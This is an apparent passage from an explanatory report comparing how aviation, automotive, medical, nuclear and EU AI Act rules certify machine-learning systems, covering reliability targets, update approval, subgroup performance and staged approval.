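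In aviation, SAE International's *AIR6988 Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021) reviewed whether existing standards were compatible with machine learning and outlined what a new one would need. SAE is writing the new standard with its European counterpart, EUROCAE, and it will be called ARP6983 in the US and ED-324 in Europe. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation of the seventh draft, describes a process in which the developer sets requirements for the data, training and model performance, and collects evidence for each. Existing standards would still apply to the rest of the aircraft.

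The draft standard covers only supervised learning, in which a model trains on examples with known answers, and only if training ends before the system enters service. It therefore excludes systems that learn in operation, reinforcement learning and, by implication, large language models, whose training combines several methods. Manufacturers cannot use it for anything above Level C, the level for major failures, so it does not cover systems whose failure could be hazardous or catastrophic.

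The limit at Level C roughly matches what testing can support. The FAA's scale allows a major failure condition about once in 100,000 flight hours. A hundred units could collect enough failure-free hours to support that rate in about four months, but they would need more than 3,000 years to support the rate allowed for a catastrophic condition. The committee, however, presents the limit as a precaution because the technology is new.

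SAE and EUROCAE planned to publish ED-324 in June 2026, but a ballot on an earlier draft had brought in about 1,800 comments. EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the committee's public work programme, lists ED-324 as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026. A study of how to extend ED-324 to reinforcement learning is due in June 2027.

The committee treats a deployed model as ordinary software, which is judged either correct or incorrect and is qualified only if correct. It also accepts that safety in machine learning means keeping errors below a threshold. A runway detector could then count as correct while missing one runway in 1,000. It could meet a single overall threshold even if all the misses were at snow-covered airports, so how the developer measures the error rate matters a lot.

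### EASA's proposals

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is writing rules to accompany the industry standard. In November 2025 it published NPA 2025-07, a set of proposed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation that are not yet law. EASA expects the proposal to maintain the current level of safety and intends it to implement the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. EASA invited public comments for three months, and the proposal is the first step of a longer rulemaking task, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*.

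Until there are final rules, manufacturers can work from EASA's non-binding concept papers. Issue 02, from March 2024, covers machine learning that assists people or works alongside them. EASA (2026) released a proposed Issue 03 in June and took comments until 12 August. The proposal adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI (in which people write the rules) and advanced automation, where the human user may be remote or absent.

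EASA noted in Issue 02 that aviation's high safety standards were pushing some applicants back towards AI based on written rules. Those applicants apparently value a system that engineers can explain over one that scores better on average.

In a paper for aviation authorities in Asia and the Pacific, EASA (2026) states that AI "cannot lower safety expectations" but that the amount of evidence should depend on the risk. An AI tool may need no approval of its own if someone independently checks everything it produces. For other systems, EASA suggests asking whether the tests cover normal, abnormal and edge-case conditions, and how the operator will detect drift after deployment.

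A developer has to define the operational design domain before answering the question about conditions. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), by researchers at the German Aerospace Center, points out that EASA makes this definition central but gives developers no further guidance on writing one. Two companies could therefore test the same landing system against quite different lists of weather and runways and both report full coverage.

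### Road vehicles

Road vehicles have several overlapping standards because a car can hurt someone even when nothing in it is broken. ISO 26262, whose second edition dates from 2018, covers faults in electrical and electronic systems, including software. Engineers rate each hazard by how severe the injuries could be (1 to 3), how often the car is in a situation where the hazard could arise (1 to 4), and how hard it would be for people to control (1 to 3). The standard combines the ratings in a table that is equivalent to adding them. A total of 10 gives the strictest level, D, while 9 gives C, 8 gives B, and 7 gives A.

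A hazard that could kill and that people could rarely control scores 3 + 4 + 3, which is level D, if it can arise during more than a tenth of driving time. If the situation takes up less than 1% of driving time, the exposure rating falls to 2 or lower, and the hazard needs level B at most. Rating hazards this way makes sense for reducing the total number of injuries, but it requires less rigour in rare situations, where machine learning often does badly. The FAA takes nearly the opposite approach when it has manufacturers assume that the airplane will meet fog.

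At level D, ISO 26262 also sets a target of less than one random hardware failure per 100 million hours. It sets no such target for software, whether written by people or learned from data.

ISO 21448 (2022) covers hazards that come from the limits of a design rather than from a fault. For example, a pedestrian detector can run exactly as built and still miss a person carrying a large mirror. Engineers classify situations as known or unknown and as safe or hazardous. They then try to shrink both hazardous groups by fixing the known cases and searching for the unknown ones. The manufacturer chooses the criterion for acceptable remaining risk and has to justify that choice.

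ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, applies these two standards to AI. It covers data selection, training, the safety argument and monitoring after release. PAS stands for "publicly available specification", a document that ISO can issue sooner than a full standard.

UL 4600, a 2020 American standard for vehicles without a human driver, requires an assurance case. This is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for its use. The standard lists topics the argument must address but sets no pass mark. The company chooses its own safety measures and must revise the argument if experience on the road contradicts it. This flexibility suits a new technology but leaves a lot to the assessor's judgement.

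Meeting these standards does not in itself give a company permission to put a vehicle on the road. In the US, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA mostly acts afterwards, through investigations and recalls such as Waymo's. Many other countries require approval before sale under United Nations regulations. UN Regulation No. 157, in force since 2021, covers cars that keep their lane without the driver's attention. Under it, a system should avoid the collisions that a competent and careful human driver would avoid. In January 2026, a UN working party approved a draft regulation for automated driving in general, which combines a safety case, audits of the company, tests, and reports from vehicles in use. UN Regulation No. 156 requires manufacturers to assess whether a software update affects an existing approval.

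### Medical devices and planned changes

A company normally has to resubmit a medical device to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) when it makes a change that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness. For a model that needs regular retraining, that could mean a new submission every few months. In December 2022, Congress let the FDA approve changes in advance through a predetermined change control plan.

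The FDA's guidance, first finalized in December 2024, describes a plan with three parts. The company lists the changes it intends to make. It sets out a protocol for making and testing each one, including the results a new version must achieve. It also assesses the benefits and risks of the changes, separately and together. If a new version passes, the company can release it without another submission. Otherwise, the old version stays in place.

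The 2019 FDA discussion paper that introduced the idea gives the example of software that monitors intensive care patients for signs that they are becoming unstable. The company plans to retrain the software on new data so that it raises fewer false alarms and still catches at least as many real emergencies. The plan would allow that change. If the company later found that the software could predict emergencies and wanted to sell it for that purpose, it would need a new review.

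A new version could pass a plan's test of total detections and still miss emergencies that the old one caught, perhaps mostly among patients on one type of ventilator. A better protocol would limit the number of these negative flips and set a separate minimum for detections in each important group. The FDA recommends test data that reflect the intended patients, by age, sex and race among other things, but leaves the exact thresholds to each plan.

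Change control also depends on the company controlling the changes. A device maker that rents a language model over the internet would need a supplier willing to keep the model, the servers and the hidden instructions the same between approved versions. Earlier evidence on dated model names suggests customers can't easily check this themselves.

### Factories and nuclear plants

IEC 61508 is the general standard for electronic safety systems in industry, such as a device that shuts a valve when the pressure in a tank gets too high. It defines four safety integrity levels (SILs), each with a reliability target that depends on whether the safety function has to act at most once a year or more often than that.

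| Level | Probability of failure on demand (rare demands) | Dangerous failures per hour (frequent or continuous demands) |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 billion to 1 in 100 million |

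System A from the first section, which fails on one task in ten, would just miss SIL 1. GPT-6.2 Astra's 2.2% error rate on Humanity's First Exam would meet the SIL 1 limit but not the SIL 2 limit, if each elementary question counted as a demand on a safety function. These limits apply to a complete safety function, and the standard also requires software to be developed with methods that become stricter at each level. The 2010 edition lists AI for fault correction as "not recommended" at SIL 2 and above, so a developer who used it there would have to justify the choice.

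The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation commissioned a study of whether AI could meet comparable demands. The resulting report, NCC Group's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), concludes that AI components can't currently achieve the same reliability as conventional software. The report isn't the regulator's policy, and its conclusion is based on the nature of the technology, not on tests of any particular system.

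British nuclear practice requires the developer of a computer-based system to show that it followed good practice at every stage, and an independent team then to examine the finished product. NCC Group sees problems with both requirements when the system uses AI. Good practice for AI is still changing, and following it may not remove faults, because nobody can trace a wrong answer to a particular design decision. The independent team can do little more than test the trained model from outside. With conventional software, the team can focus on boundary values, such as 499 and 500 feet, and reasonably assume that the program behaves predictably between them. A neural network can fail far from any boundary that a tester would think of.

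Updates are harder to approve for similar reasons. Training a neural network on the same data in a different order can produce a noticeably different model. NCC Group therefore expects almost any change to the data, the algorithm or the training process to require complete revalidation. A change elsewhere in the plant, such as a new sensor, can also make the old test data unsuitable. NCC Group considers AI that learns during operation unlikely to be justifiable at all.

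The report is too optimistic on one point. It states that an AI component, like any software, will always give the same output for the same input. That can be true of a small network on dedicated hardware, but commercial language models can give different outputs for the same input, even at temperature 0. A plant that used one as an independent check on its operators might get a different answer each time it submitted the same query.

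British nuclear law can still allow AI. It requires operators to make risks as low as reasonably practicable, and AI can pass that test if it removes more risk than it adds. For example, the case for using a robot in a job that now exposes a worker to radiation is good if its failures would have negligible consequences and recovering from them is no more dangerous than doing the job by hand. The case is poor if someone has to enter a more dangerous area to retrieve the robot. NCC Group is also doubtful about replacing a conventional system that already works with an AI that is slightly better on some inputs, because the AI adds new ways to fail.

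### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act applies across industries. It classes certain uses as high-risk, including systems that decide who gets a job or a loan and safety components in many regulated products. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be appropriately accurate and robust, and consistently so throughout their life. Providers must state a system's accuracy in its instructions. If a system keeps learning after release, they must also limit the risk of feedback loops, in which its own biased outputs influence what it learns later.

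The Act gives no figure for "appropriate". Article 9 requires providers to test against metrics and probability thresholds they set beforehand, and European standards bodies are working on the details. The word "consistently" could refer to overall accuracy or to individual decisions. A hiring system could stay at 90% accuracy for two years and still give the same applicant different decisions on different days.

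The Act's rules on updates are similar to the FDA's. A substantial change to a high-risk system requires a new assessment, but changes the provider planned and documented at the first assessment don't count as substantial. The instructions must also describe, where appropriate, how the system performs for the particular groups of people it is meant for.

The requirements haven't taken effect yet. An amendment that entered into force in July 2026 delayed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for most high-risk uses, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for regulated products, as The National Law Review (July 2026) reports in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. Aircraft and cars mostly remain under their own laws, but their regulators have to take the Act's requirements into account when they write new rules, as EASA is doing.

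### The requirements side by side

The table compares the main rules.

| Sector | Target | Updates | Subgroups and rare conditions | Could a general-purpose model qualify? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation | One catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours, per failure condition; process objectives for software | Manufacturer assesses each change; the draft standard excludes learning in service | Evidence must cover the declared operating conditions | Not under the draft standard |
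| Roads | Rates for random hardware failures; otherwise criteria that the company justifies, or a careful human driver | Company revises its safety argument and checks whether the approval still holds | ISO 26262 lowers the level for rare situations; ISO 21448 requires a search for unknown hazards | Only as part of a vehicle with its own safety argument |
| Medicine (FDA) | Evidence of safety and effectiveness for a stated use; no common rate | Advance approval for planned changes; new submission for other significant ones | Test data should reflect the intended patients | Only for a stated medical use, with controlled versions |
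| Nuclear and industry | SIL bands; in the UK, risk as low as reasonably practicable | Probably complete revalidation after retraining | Data must cover accidents and equipment faults | Very unlikely for protection; possible where failure is harmless |
| EU AI Act | "Appropriate" accuracy; no rate | New assessment for substantial changes, except planned ones | Performance for specific groups, where appropriate | Yes, within a high-risk system that meets the rules |

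General-purpose models do badly in the last column mainly because regulators approve products for specific uses. A company can define success and failure for software that flags collapsed lungs, and it can sample the patients, but nobody can do that for a model that answers any question from anyone. A company that wants approval has to restrict the model to one use and gather evidence for that use, so the product it submits is no longer general-purpose.

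### People are inconsistent too

Regulators already license people, even though people are unreliable. Radiologists can disagree with each other about the same scan, or with their own reading of it from a month earlier. Drivers get tired and look at their phones. No authority asks a surgeon or a pilot to prove a failure rate of one in a billion, so it can seem unfair to demand that of a machine that does the same job better.

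Licensing works because an examiner can assume that a person who handles the situations tested can also handle similar ones. A driving test takes less than an hour and covers only a few situations. The examiner doesn't check whether a candidate who recognises a pedestrian in a blue coat would also recognise one in a red coat. AI performance is uneven, so this assumption is unsafe. A model that passes the same test has shown that it can handle those situations, and perhaps not much more.

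People also tend to make different mistakes, so a second radiologist catches some of the tumours the first one misses. A second copy of a model may miss exactly the same ones, so a patient who goes to another hospital that uses the model may get the same wrong answer. Human mistakes aren't fully independent, since a faint tumour is hard for everyone to see. But no human habit spreads to a whole profession overnight, whereas Waymo's school-bus fault reached its fleet in a single software release.

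A licence also belongs to one person, whose abilities usually change slowly, yet airline pilots still go back for a check about every six months. A retrained model is more like a new driver using the old driver's licence. Drivers also have a reason to be careful, because they may be hurt or go to prison if they cause a crash. A company can lose money or its permit, but that penalty doesn't immediately change how its model behaves.

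NCC Group points out that a doctor trusts a laboratory's result because the laboratory has been consistently right for years and is accountable for its work. Trusting a machine requires a similar record from the same version doing the same job, and frequent updates make that record hard to build.

Some of the comparison carries over. Many places don't let new teenage drivers drive late at night or with several passengers, which is much like restricting a system's operational design domain. California similarly barred Waymo's cars from freeways. Human performance is also a sensible benchmark when AI would take over a whole human job and the operator can measure how well both the AI and humans do it. UN Regulation No. 157 already uses this benchmark for some collisions.

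The argument is strongest where strict rules would keep a less safe system in place. Suppose pilots make a certain fatal mistake once in 100,000 flights and an AI would make it once in a million. Replacing the pilots in that task would prevent nine out of ten of those accidents, even though the AI's error rate would still be far above one in a billion. A regulator would reject the AI as an aircraft component but might accept it as a replacement pilot. EASA's principle that AI can't lower safety expectations doesn't settle which comparison is right. However, pilots also catch mistakes made by machines and by each other, so a fair comparison would have to include the accidents they prevent, which are rarely recorded.

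### Exclusion or staged approval

The cautious position is to keep machine learning out of the most critical functions, at least for now. The draft aviation standard does this directly with its Level C limit. Bloomfield and Rushby would do it through system design, using AI for useful work but basing the safety claim on simpler components that engineers understand. NCC Group would likewise justify using AI by showing that the wider system can tolerate or catch its failures. All three accept machine learning in a dangerous plant or vehicle, as long as a wrong answer can't cause a disaster by itself.

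Supporters of staged approval would start with functions whose failure has minor consequences and use that experience to approve more critical ones. EASA's roadmap similarly progresses from assistance towards advanced automation. NCC Group also recommends trying out assurance methods on systems with limited control before applying them to fully autonomous ones.

*Approach Towards Semi-Automated Certification for Low Criticality ML-Enabled Airborne Applications* (Sridhar, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes what the first stage might involve. It covers only Level D software, whose failure has minor effects, and only models that stop learning before release. Automated tests and human reviewers score a system's development, verification, quality assurance and version control. The scores are combined into a weighted average out of 100, and 90 or more counts as "Optimal Assurance". After approval,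 the company monitors the system, and significant updates can trigger recertification.

Part of the method was tried on a program that identifies military and civilian vehicles from the air. The program met its overall accuracy requirements even though it did worse on some classes of vehicle than on others, and its performance fell with noisy images. Later monitoring found vehicles and conditions that were missing from the original data. The project had no structured process for updates after certification, which lowered its score.

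Like an average benchmark score, the final score can hide a poor result in one part. If the four processes had equal weight, a system could get 60 for verification and 100 for the other three, for a total of 90, or "Optimal Assurance", even though it had done badly on the tests of whether it works. Sridhar and colleagues let the weights vary with the system, which helps, but a separate minimum for each part, and for each class of vehicle, would be safer. Level D is a reasonable place to discover such problems because the consequences there are small.

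It is less clear how far experience at one level can support approval at the next. A function whose failure would be catastrophic needs a far longer failure-free record than one whose failure would be minor. The early stages can show whether the developer's predictions about failures come true, whether monitoring catches drift and how often updates break something. A regulator could reasonably give a developer with a good record more freedom at the next level. But if a model has spent ten years advising pilots who could ignore it, its record doesn't show what would have happened if they had followed all its advice. A regulator would need to know that before letting the model fly without them.
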